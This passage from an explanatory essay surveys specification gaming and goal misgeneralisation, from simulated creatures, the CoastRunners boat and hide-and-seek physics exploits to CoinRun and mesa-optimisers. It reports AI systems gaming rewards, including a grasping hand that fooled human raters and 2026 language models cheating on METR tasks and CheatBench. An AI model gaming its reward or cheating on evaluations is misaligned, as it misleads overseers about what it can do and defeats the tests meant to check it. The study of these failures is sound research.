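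energy after a step = energy before × (1 + (ωΔt)²)

Here Δt is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the weight swings. A real spring of this kind would keep the same energy forever. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a simulated weight that takes about six seconds per swing (ω = 1) gains 1 per cent more energy in each simulated second. One that swings ten times faster (ω = 10) gains 1 per cent at every step and has 2.7 times its initial energy after one second. A creature that twitches quickly can therefore gain energy from the simulation's numerical error.

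With Sims's jumpers, the error was instead in the collision code, which threw a creature into the air if two corners of its body touched in a certain way. Sims corrected these faults, and the creatures then evolved movements that obeyed the laws of physics. On *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, the page for his video, he points to a reel of "bloopers" showing unexpected methods of cheating.

Lehman and colleagues report a later case in which Cheney and others bred soft robots made of small cells. The team wanted bodies that moved by squeezing and stretching. To save computation, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, because the team assumed small bodies were more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During a long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact and pushed them back up. These repeated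 pushes made the robot vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. To prevent this, the team set a minimum body size, adjusted the calculation of the time step and added damping where a body touched the ground.

Reinforcement-learning agents can use such errors too, as OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents did in a contest between two teams.

### A walk without feet

In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues developed a way for a six-legged robot to keep walking after being damaged. While the robot was still intact, they used evolution in a simulator to build a large collection of gaits. Once damaged, the robot could try the promising ones until it found one that still worked, which took under two minutes.

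To get variety, the team sorted the gaits by how much of the time each of the robot's six feet touched the ground, and looked for the fastest gait in every combination. In one combination, none of the feet touched the ground at all. The team expected to find no working gait there, because they assumed the robot couldn't walk without its feet, but the program found one. The video showed the robot flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows.

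The score ignored the first few tenths of a second so that the starting position wouldn't affect the measurement. This helped the robot, because its feet could touch the ground during that time without counting. But the team had asked for fast movement without the feet, and the robot achieved that without exploiting a physics error. Lehman and colleagues class this as an unexpected but valid solution.

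### The boat that did not finish the race

The racing game CoastRunners provides a reinforcement-learning example similar to the falling towers. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that most people think the aim of the game is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

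OpenAI assumed that a boat with a high score would also be racing well, and included the game in an internal set of tests for learning methods. The agent it trained drove in a large circle in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets again and again and timing its circle to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, on average it scored 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course normally.

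Some invented numbers show when circling scores more than racing. Suppose each target is worth 100 points. A boat that races hits 40 targets, finishes after two minutes and can score no more. A boat that circles takes 20 seconds to reach the lagoon, hits nothing on the way, and then hits three targets every 10 seconds.

| Length of the attempt | Points for racing | Points for circling |
|---|---|---|
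| 2 minutes | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 minutes | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| 4 minutes | 4,000 | 6,600 |

The racing boat earns points slightly faster until it finishes the race. It then stops scoring, and the circling boat passes its score after a little over two and a half minutes. In a four-minute attempt, a bonus for finishing would have to exceed 2,600 points to make racing the better choice. In a ten-minute attempt, the circling boat would score 17,400 points, and the bonus would have to exceed 13,400. A simpler solution would be to stop the targets from reappearing, since the lagoon would then be worth only 300 points.

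OpenAI says the game's points depend on hitting targets, so fires and collisions lower the boat's score only if they slow it down. If accidents lengthened the average lap from 10 seconds to 12.5, the boat would still complete 17 laps in a four-minute attempt and score 5,100 points.

Unlike a runner stuck in a local optimum, the boat scored more by circling than it could have by racing normally. The timing of the circle is also good evidence that the reward shaped the behaviour, because a boat that had drifted into the lagoon by chance would have reached the targets at random moments.

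Clark and Amodei suggest several remedies. An agent could learn from recordings of people playing, most of whom try to finish the race. People could rate the agent's attempts, and a few ratings might have been enough to stop the circling. Or an agent could train on many similar games and infer what such games usually reward. They warn that this last method can also go wrong, because an agent trained on games with little penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving it as minor where it is dangerous.

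### What counts as specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from DeepMind, uses the term for behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective but doesn't produce the intended result. Victoria Krakovna started a public catalogue of examples in 2018 with about 30 entries, and it had around 60 when the article was published. She includes clear exploits and leaves out behaviour that is only surprising or only poor, so a runner that flails its arms but runs well doesn't qualify.

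One of the article's examples is a simulated robot arm that had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching it. A stacked block has a high bottom face, but so does a block lying upside down. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. To rule that out, the reward also had to depend on whether the red block was the right way up and lined up with the blue one. Such conditions are easy to leave out until someone has seen the trick.

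Krakovna and colleagues trace the boat's circling to reward shaping, which means giving an agent smaller rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. OpenAI's account differs a little, because the target points were the game's own score and not something added to help the boat finish. The mathematical point still applies. Extra rewards can change which policy is best, unless they have a particular form:

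extra reward = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Φ assigns a value to each state, and γ is the discount factor. If Φ is the boat's distance along the course in metres and there is no discounting, the boat earns 50 for moving 50 metres forward and loses 50 for moving the same distance back. A full circle therefore earns nothing, whereas points for targets that keep reappearing don't cancel out.

Human ratings don't completely solve the problem either. In one example from the DeepMind article, people trained a simulated hand by judging its attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen.

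A mathematical paper helps explain why such gaps are so common. According to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, if an agent can choose its actions with any mixture of probabilities, two different rewards can be safe from gaming only if one of them is constant. Safe here means that a change in the policy which raises the average of the first reward never lowers the average of the second. (This leaves aside pairs of rewards that rank every policy in the same order.)

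The reason is geometric. A policy can be represented as a point in space whose coordinates are how often, on average, it takes each action in each state. A reward is then a direction in which total reward increases. If the designer's real goal and the reward point in even slightly different directions, some small change to the policy will increase one and decrease the other. This shows only that a harmful change exists, not that training will make it. The paper also shows that non-trivial safe pairs always exist if the agent can choose from only a finite set of policies.

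### Faulty score, faulty simulator or welcome surprise

Two questions help tell these cases apart: first, whether the behaviour would still score well if the simulator worked as intended, and then whether the designers would accept it as doing the task.

| Case | Would it score in a sound simulator? | Did the designers accept it? | What was at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's falling towers | Yes | No | The score |
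| Sims's twitching swimmers | No | No | The simulator |
| The boat in the lagoon | Yes | No | The score |
| The elbow-walking robot | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

The difference matters in practice because the two problems need different repairs. Stopping the twitching meant fixing the physics engine rather than the formula for swimming speed, but the towers would have fallen even in a perfect physics engine.

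In some cases the physical model is also the score, so a fault in one is a fault in the other. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and used their model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The winning arrangement put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, but the next results broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

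Lehman and colleagues separate faulty scores from faulty simulators. Krakovna and colleagues count exploiting either one as specification gaming, because they include the training environment in the specification. In their view, a designer who relies on a buggy simulator has made a wrong assumption about the task, and designers can make the same kind of mistake outside simulators. For example, someone who sets up an AI system to manage traffic might assume, without thinking about it, that the traffic software has no security holes.

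Whether designers accept a solution depends on what they wanted it for. A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary method to train an agent on Q\*bert, an old Atari game. The agent completed the first level in a way that triggered an unknown bug, which made the game keep awarding points instead of moving on. The best known score rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million. That is a record if the purpose is to compare how well learning methods maximise a score, but the agent stopped after one level, so the solution is less useful if the purpose is to play Q\*bert.

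A surprising solution can be good or bad. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped Lego block with Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts didn't expect the move, but it helped AlphaGo win, which was what its designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to sort them. That seems right for unclear cases, though few people would say the circling boat raced well. An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when the score rewards the right one, as the CoinRun agent later did.

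### A language model whose score depends on the rules

Krakovna and colleagues also expected the problem to grow, because a more capable learning method can find intricate loopholes that a weaker one would miss. By 2026, cheating had become common enough to interfere with measurements of what AI systems can do.

METR (2026), a non-profit research group that tests AI models, tried in June to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI. A 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a person would need, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR used a set of software tasks and counted an attempt as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task did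 not allow. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up.

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

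An invented example shows how a scoring rule can make so much difference. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of three task lengths. It succeeds honestly seven times and cheats once on 4-hour tasks, succeeds honestly four times and cheats three times on 16-hour tasks, and succeeds honestly twice and cheats five times on 64-hour tasks.

If cheating counts as failure, the success rates are 70, 40 and 20 per cent, and they fall to 50 per cent at a task length of about 10 hours. If it counts as success, the rates are 80, 70 and 70 per cent, so the 50 per cent point is somewhere beyond the longest task. If the tester excludes the cheating attempts, the rates are 78, 57 and 40 per cent, and the 50 per cent point is about 28 hours, but the 40 per cent rate is based on only five attempts. METR had a worse shortage of data, because excluding the cheating attempts left it with none for several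 of the most informative long tasks.

METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. But it judged that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of the best existing systems, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says that this review was meant to protect confidential information and that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In a later METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe such capabilities as getting harder to measure.

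The behaviour occurs in several models and kinds of task. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, gives agents difficult tasks in ten categories and plants opportunities to cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates from 11 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok, with DeepSeek and Google's Gemini both at 75. The benchmark covers only the planted opportunities, so a low rate doesn't show that a model is honest elsewhere.

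These results fit the definition of specification gaming, because the model gets credit without doing the task as intended. But the evidence about the cause is weaker than for the boat. OpenAI trained the boat on the same points that it collected by circling. METR's scores came from a test, so we can't tell from them how the model acquired the habit.

Earlier training may well explain it. IT Brew notes that many recent gains in reasoning came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, and that this training can also reward shortcuts. METR adds that the instructions and the wording of a task can change how often a model cheats. To separate these influences, a developer could train copies of one model with different rewards, then give them the same tasks in the same words and compare how often they cheat.

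## OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, 2019

OpenAI researchers used a game of hide-and-seek to see what agents would learn when two teams compete and each team's task changes whenever the other improves. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the targets reappear however well the boat plays, and DeepMind's obstacle courses didn't get harder as the runners improved. The reward in hide-and-seek depended almost entirely on who could see whom, but the agents learned to build shelters, climb over walls with ramps and ride on boxes.

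### The rules of the game

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, boxes and ramps. Each game lasted 240 steps. The seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena.

An agent moved by applying a force to itself. It could also turn, grab an object in front of it, or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object could unlock it. An agent could see only what was in front of it and not hidden behind something else.

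There was no reward during the preparation phase. In each of the other 144 steps, every hider earned 1 point if the whole team was out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. If s is the share of those steps in which a seeker could see a hider, then:

each seeker's score = 144 × (2s − 1)

Seekers who saw a hider half the time scored 0, and those who saw one three-quarters of the time scored 72. The hiders got the same score with the sign reversed. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for going too far outside the play area, so agents earned nothing just for moving a box or climbing a ramp.

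The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation, the method DeepMind had used for its runners, and by self-play, so their opponents were learning too. According to OpenAI, a second network estimated future reward during training and could use information about objects and agents that the players couldn't see.

### Six strategies in order

| Games played, roughly | Team | What the agents learned |
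|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | To run away and to chase |
| 25 million | Hiders | To push boxes together or against walls and lock them, making a shelter |
| 100 million | Seekers | To push a ramp up to the shelter and climb in |
| 110 million | Hiders | To take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers | To bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter |
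| 458 million | Hiders | To lock all the boxes before building the shelter |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which puts the start of box riding slightly later, at almost 390 million games.

Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end at the fourth strategy, because locking the ramps seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. But the seekers could still climb a locked ramp. The boxes were too high to get onto from the ground, so the seekers brought a box to the ramp instead of bringing the ramp to the shelter. The researchers called the result box surfing.

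### How each team changes the other's problem

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) had named this process an autocurriculum a few months earlier. A curriculum is a series of tasks in a useful order, like the DeepMind track on which the hurdles grew taller. In an autocurriculum, the learners create the series themselves, because solving one social task often creates another.

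Leibo and colleagues begin with a one-player game in which the player places black stones on a 19 by 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best plan is to put stones all along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent with white stones turns the game into Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

The following invented numbers show how this works in hide-and-seek. Each cell gives the share of steps in which the seekers see a hider, followed by the score from the formula above.

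| What the hiders do | Seekers chase on foot | Seekers fetch a ramp | Gain from fetching a ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run away | 70%, +58 | 60%, +29 | −29 |
| Build a shelter | 10%, −115 | 60%, +29 | +144 |
| Build a shelter and lock the ramps away | 10%, −115 | 5%, −130 | −14 |

While the hiders only run, a seeker wastes time by fetching a ramp, and training makes this action less likely. Once the hiders build shelters, the same action gains 144 points and training strongly reinforces it. When the hiders respond by locking the ramps away, trying to fetch one wastes time again. Only the hiders' behaviour changes during this process, and the reward formula stays the same.

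The timing in the real experiment fits this explanation. The hiders played about 100 million games without learning to put ramps out of reach, which would have gained them little while the seekers weren't using the ramps. After the seekers started using ramps, the hiders learned to lock them away within about 10 million games.

*AutoDIME* (2022) reports the same pattern in a modified version of the game with two hiders and two seekers. The hiders' reward fell as the seekers learned to chase, rose when the hiders barricaded themselves, fell when the seekers used ramps, and rose again when the hiders took the ramps away. This time the hiders dragged the ramps inside their barricades instead of locking them at the edge of the arena. The published curve for all four stages comes from a single random seed.

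Competition doesn't always lead to progress like this. In rock-paper-scissors, when one player learns to beat rock with paper, the opponent learns to play scissors, and the two can cycle through the same moves forever. Hide-and-seek gave the agents more to discover, but box surfing didn't appear until about 270 million games after the hiders had learned to lock the ramps.

One likely reason is that surfing doesn't help a seeker until it rides the box to the shelter. Before that, it has to bring the box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, get onto the box and grab it. If each of those four actions happened by chance in one game in 100, independently of the others, all four would happen in only one game in 100 million.

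Batch size, the amount of experience used for each update, also mattered. OpenAI reports that with the two smallest sizes it tried, 8,000 and 16,000, the agents never learned to lock the ramps away within the number of games allowed. They did learn to with larger batches, and increasing the batch size further made training much faster but only slightly reduced the number of games needed.

### Hoped-for strategies and flaws in the physics

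The team had hoped for tool use, and Quanta Magazine reports that none of the first four strategies surprised them, but box surfing did. A person standing on a crate can't slide it along by pulling it, because the push of their feet cancels the pull. The simulated agents could, because they could apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, and if an agent held on to the box beneath it, the box moved too.

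The agents found other tricks that the designers had not intended. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand and published accounts of surprising AI behaviour, reports that the arena at first had no boundary. Hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run backwards with it, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, and they could run forever. The trade publication Packt Hub called this behaviour rare in its 2019 summary of OpenAI's findings. The team stopped it by enclosing the arena and penalising agents that went too far outside.

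The hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that made it pass through the wall and out of play. The seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

Locking a ramp at the edge of the arena and pushing it through a wall had nearly the same effect on the game. Either way, the seekers couldn't bring the ramp to the shelter, so the hiders stayed out of sight for longer and training reinforced what they did. The designers saw locking the ramp as a clever defence and pushing it through the wall as exploiting a fault in the simulator, but the reward depended only on who was visible, so it could not favour one over the other.

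Staying out of sight is a good measure of hiding, whereas the points in the boat race were a poor measure of racing. The weakness here was in the physics, so Dharna and colleagues class the case as a flaw in the environment. They say the endless running could also count as a flaw in the reward, because the OpenAI team changed both the environment and the reward to stop it.

Box surfing is harder to classify. Baker and colleagues count it among their six strategies, some of which OpenAI says "we did not know our environment supported." Baker told Quanta Magazine that it was exciting to see, but it depends on a force that no real body could produce. The designers kept it and blocked the endless running, so the well-known sequence of six partly reflects which tricks they chose to block. If agents had been able to push themselves only while touching the ground, the sequence would probably have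 stopped at four.

### How much the designers built in

The agents arguably found only what the designers had put there. The designers supplied ramps that reached over walls and boxes that locked, and they gave the hiders a head start. Baker and colleagues partly agree, saying that the environment limits the possible strategies and that agents in it will probably not go beyond the six.

OpenAI's researchers also have evidence that the objects alone were not enough. They trained other agents among the same kinds of objects, but rewarded them for exploring instead of for winning a game. The program counted how often an agent had reached each state and rewarded it for reaching rare ones. In a common version of this method, the bonus for the Nth visit is 1/√N, so the agent gets 1 for the first visit and 0.1 for the hundredth. Groth and colleagues later gave their small humanoid a similar curiosity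 reward, but based it on prediction errors instead of visit counts.

When the counts covered only the boxes' positions, the count-based agents moved boxes around with no obvious purpose. When the counts covered everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, less of what the count-based agents did with the boxes looked meaningful. Neither group built shelters as the hide-and-seek agents did. The team judged these differences mainly by watching the agents, though a shelter is easy to recognise.

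The comparison with the exploring agents shows that the reward mattered, but not how much of the result came from competition, because those agents had no opponents and no reason to hide. To separate the effects of reward and competition, a team could train hiders against seekers that never get better at chasing. If those hiders still learned to lock the ramps away, the arms-race explanation would be wrong.

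Other results partly support the objection. When Baker and colleagues reduced the random variation between games, fewer of the six strategies appeared. So competition produced the full sequence only in a suitable environment, much as DeepMind's runners learned to jump only because their track had gaps. But the agents sometimes did things the team had not planned for, such as when hiders in a variant of the game learned to trap the seekers.

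The designers gave the agents movable boxes and ramps and hoped for some of the uses, but they didn't demonstrate any of those uses or reward them directly. The shelters are therefore emergent in the same sense as the runners' jumps, even though the team expected shelters. Box surfing is also emergent in that sense, and it surprised the team.

### Whether the skills worked outside the game

Baker and colleagues used five new tasks to test whether agents that built shelters in hide-and-seek had learned something general about moving objects, or only what to do in that one game. They trained these agents further on each task, then compared them with agents that started from random weights and with agents first trained to explore.

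| Task | What the agent had to do | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch boxes move out of sight and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the exploring agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock several boxes in an order it had to discover | Slightly better than both |
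| Construction from a blueprint | Move boxes to marked places | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder | Same final score as starting from random weights, but slightly slower to learn |

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three of the five tasks. They had no advantage in building a shelter around a cylinder, even though they had played hundreds of millions of games in which shelters were the main defence. Agents from later stages of the game also handled objects no better in these tests than agents from earlier stages, so the new strategies weren't a sign of steadily improving skill with objects in general.

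OpenAI suggests that the agents' skills were "entangled and difficult to fine-tune". If the network stored the skill of moving a box together with everything else that usually happens while hiding, it couldn't easily reuse that skill on its own. The team didn't test this explanation directly, but it would explain why an agent could place a box precisely in one setting but not in another.

Some outside researchers had doubts at the time. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss firm Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he saw no groundbreaking methods in the work, and that the result was less surprising after earlier successes in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked whether such projects aim to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to enable them to solve problems they have never met. Judging by their results on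 the five tasks, the hide-and-seek agents were much closer to being fitted to one niche.

### Training on many games instead of one

DeepMind tried to give agents more general skills by training them on a huge variety of games. Its *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) describes XLand, a simulated universe in which a program generates both the worlds and the rules. In a simple game, a player might have to stand near a purple cube. In a competitive one, each player might have to see the opponent without being seen.

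Other players were still an important source of new problems, but a program also picked training tasks that were neither too hard nor too easy for the agent, and adjusted its choices as the agent improved. Five generations of agents trained this way, each building on the one before. The last generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, and each agent took 200 billion training steps.

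The researchers kept some games out of training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The final agents earned some reward in every computer-generated test task except a few that even a person could not have done. They also did well on some hand-designed games without extra training. They adapted to a new complex task after 30 minutes of further training, whereas agents that started from scratch could not learn such tasks at all.

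That is much stronger evidence of general skill than OpenAI's five tests, although the new games were set in the same universe and had similar kinds of goals. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable because the tasks and training differed, but they suggest that variety in training matters more for general skill than long competition in one game.

The XLand agents sometimes used objects as tools, for example to block an opponent's view or to make a ramp. DeepMind is cautious about interpreting this behaviour, which often looked accidental even though it occurred consistently. Agents often seemed to keep changing things until they reached a state that earned reward. An agent that moves blocks around until one happens to work as a ramp can succeed regularly without having planned to make one.

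### Hide-and-seek with a pretrained model, 2026

*AgentGarten* (2026) describes a version of the same game with one hider and one seeker. Each role is played by a pretrained AI model, which had already learned what ramps are for before playing. The hider prepares the scene, and then the seeker takes its turn. The model sees the arena only as pictures from the player's viewpoint and acts by writing short Python programs.

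The model keeps notes, called a playbook, for each role. After each round of five games, it reviews what it did and saw in that role, works out what went wrong and adds lessons to the playbook for use in the next round. The playbooks began empty. By round 4 the hider had used panels to build a shelter, and by round 10 the seeker had used a ramp to climb over a wall. The shelter took at most 20 games and the ramp at most 50, compared with roughly 25 million and 100 million in 2019.

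*AgentGarten* presents its results in the abstract as a large gain in learning efficiency, but warns in the main text against treating these figures as a direct comparison. OpenAI's agents started with random weights and had to learn everything by playing, although they received exact information about the objects they could see. The model in *AgentGarten* had already learned about objects, tools and space from material on the web. That material may have included accounts of the 2019 experiment, in which case the model's use of a ramp to get over a wall was not much of a discovery.

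The behaviour also has a different cause. In OpenAI's experiment, reward changed the network's weights until climbing a ramp became likely. In the newer one, a tactic carries over between rounds because the model writes it down and later decides to use it. Competition may also matter less, since the same method of practice and note-taking improved results in several worlds without it. Two cars that had to swap ends of a one-lane bridge took 71 seconds in the first round and 41 in the fourth, and the score of a wheel loader moving rocks went from 30 out of 100 to 0, back to 30 and then to 91. With only one attempt per round, these figures are too noisy to show how large the improvement was, but they make it harder to attribute the hide-and-seek tactics to competition alone.

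## The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents got little use from their skills on new tasks. An agent trained on the video game CoinRun, by contrast, kept its skills in new levels but used them to run to the wrong place. Its reward was correct, so this case lets us separate what training rewards from what the trained agent pursues.

### What happened when the coin moved

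*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how well agents perform on levels they have not seen. The character starts on the far left and the coin lies on the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. A level ends when the character touches an obstacle and dies, when it gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 of these levels with proximal policy optimisation, the method DeepMind used for its runners. The reward was 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In training the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach. The agent still avoided enemies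 and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The same thing happened with several random seeds.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, only slightly more often than a program that ignores the picture and picks at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. That program got the coin 55.50 per cent of the time, because many coins lie on or near the route. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's extra 3.63 points may come only from dying and getting stuck less often. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

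Langosco and colleagues compared their agent with a different baseline, a policy for which the coin is invisible. Their agent missed the coin less often than this baseline did, so the coin may have had a small influence on where the agent went.

The researchers also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly improved the results. A reader called adamShimi, commenting on an earlier write-up of the project, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), took the chart to show that the failures fell to about a third.

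Rough arithmetic shows why so few levels can matter. Suppose one policy always gets the coin, and another always runs to the end and picks up 55 per cent of moved coins by accident. If no coins move in training, both average 10 points a level, so the reward doesn't distinguish them. If 2 per cent of coins move, the second policy averages 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5.5 = 9.91. The gap is small, but it always favours going for the coin, and it can shape the policy over millions of training steps.

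### Why the reward was not at fault

The racing boat scored highly by circling because its game gave points for the wrong thing. CoinRun's designers wanted the agent to get the coin, and according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), it receives a reward if and only if it does. But in the training levels, pursuing a different goal would have earned just as much reward.

| Level | Reward for heading to the coin | Reward for heading to the right-hand end |
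|---|---|---|
| Training, coin at the end | 10 | 10 |
| Test, coin on the route | 10 | 10 |
| Test, coin off the route | 10 | 0 |

The reward an agent gets while it misbehaves can distinguish this kind of failure from a faulty score. The boat's reward was high, but the CoinRun agent often got none. Fixing the CoinRun agent only required different training levels, whereas the boat needed a different reward.

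You could still blame the designers for always putting the coin in the same place. Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" in a broad sense that includes the training environment, and in that sense the specification was flawed. But an agent that runs past the coin isn't gaming the specification, because it fails to meet the stated objective.

The reward explains only part of what the agent did. It reinforced running right, because that led to the coin, but not running past a coin, which no training level made possible. The agent kept running right in levels where doing so no longer earned a reward.

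Two policies that earn the same reward can differ in how easily a network learns them. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the real one or gives more frequent feedback. Running right is very simple because the agent can do it without recognising a coin.

### Which goal the agent learned

Langosco and colleagues found that "reach the end of the level" is not quite the right description of the agent. They trained a network with two outputs, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which selects the agent's actions. The critic estimates future reward, which serves as the baseline in training. The actor does not use the critic's estimate to select actions.

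The researchers checked the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference. So the critic had linked reward to the end wall. The researchers then made that wall permeable. If the actor had learned the same link, it should have stopped at the wall or gone back to it, but it passed through all 114 times it got there and kept moving right.

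The actor's behaviour therefore fits "move right", while the critic's estimates fit "be at the wall". Ordinary levels could not have revealed the difference, because the wall stopped the agent. Further tests might show that "move right" is several narrower habits, so any goal we name only summarises the tests so far.

The same researchers found related failures in other games:

- An agent that always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the cheese moved.
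- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and went for the gem 89 per cent of the time.
- An agent rewarded for opening chests, in mazes where keys were scarce, went out of its way to collect every key when there were twice as many keys as chests.

### When a failure counts as goal misgeneralisation

An agent that stumbles around at random in a new level has failed, but it hasn't pursued the wrong goal. Goal misgeneralisation requires competent behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to test for it. They ask which explains an agent's path better, a goal or a fixed set of reactions:

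probability of the path, given some goal = sum over goals of (prior for the goal × probability of the path under that goal)

They calculate a matching sum over "devices", simple rules that map what is in front of the agent to an action. Suppose there are 10 equally likely goals, and a path has a probability of 0.2 under one of them and 0 under the rest. The sum over goals is 0.02. If there are 1,000 equally likely devices, and two of them would produce the path with certainty, the sum over devices is 0.002. The sum over goals is ten times larger, so the method counts the path as goal-directed. If the agent also earns little reward, its behaviour is a case of goal misgeneralisation.

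They tested the method on paths they had constructed in a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path heading efficiently to the wrong square was goal-directed. The probability was about 0.07 for a path from a policy that had memorised one route and otherwise moved at random. They say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that also covers systems trained without reward. A system meets the definition if, in a new setting, it has the abilities needed for the intended goal but its behaviour fits some other goal. The test for ability is whether a little extra training or a better prompt would quickly produce good performance. The paper states that the system need not represent a goal internally or want to pursue one.

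Their examples include an agent that had to collect apples while avoiding monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so it collected fewer apples. Another agent learned to chop trees so well that it cleared nearly all of them, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. The prompt for the language model Gopher contained ten worked examples of sums with two unknowns, in which it had to ask for the missing values. When it then had to add 6 and 2, it asked what 6 was. Most of these cases were deliberate demonstrations, so, as Shah and colleagues point out, they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

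The distinction between ability and goal matters when fixing an agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans by predicting the results of its actions. Better predictions would normally help it in unfamiliar settings, but if it judges those results by the wrong standard, better predictions make it more effective at reaching the wrong goal.

### Two meanings of "the model optimises a goal"

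People often say that a reward-trained model "optimises a goal". This can mean that the training program adjusts the network's weights to increase reward, which is true of every agent trained this way. It can also mean that the finished network compares possible actions and picks the one that best serves some goal, but high reward doesn't prove that it does this.

Suppose one CoinRun policy has only habits, such as running right on clear ground and jumping at a gap or a monster. Another predicts where several sequences of moves would lead and chooses the one that ends furthest right. In most levels, both would do the same things and earn the same reward. But in a level where the only way forward starts with a detour to the left, the first policy would get stuck against an obstacle, while the second would turn back, provided it could predict far enough ahead.

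Evan Hubinger and four co-authors named the second kind of system a mesa-optimiser in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that runs an optimisation process of its own. The paper calls the training program that produces it the base optimiser. An image classifier usually isn't a mesa-optimiser, because it doesn't search through options itself, even though training optimises it to make few errors. A mesa-optimiser would have its own standard for comparing options, which might differ from the reward. In the imaginary CoinRun planner, that standard is distance to the right.

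Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and that goal misgeneralisation can occur without it. A policy made only of habits could also have run past the coin.

### Turner's argument about reward

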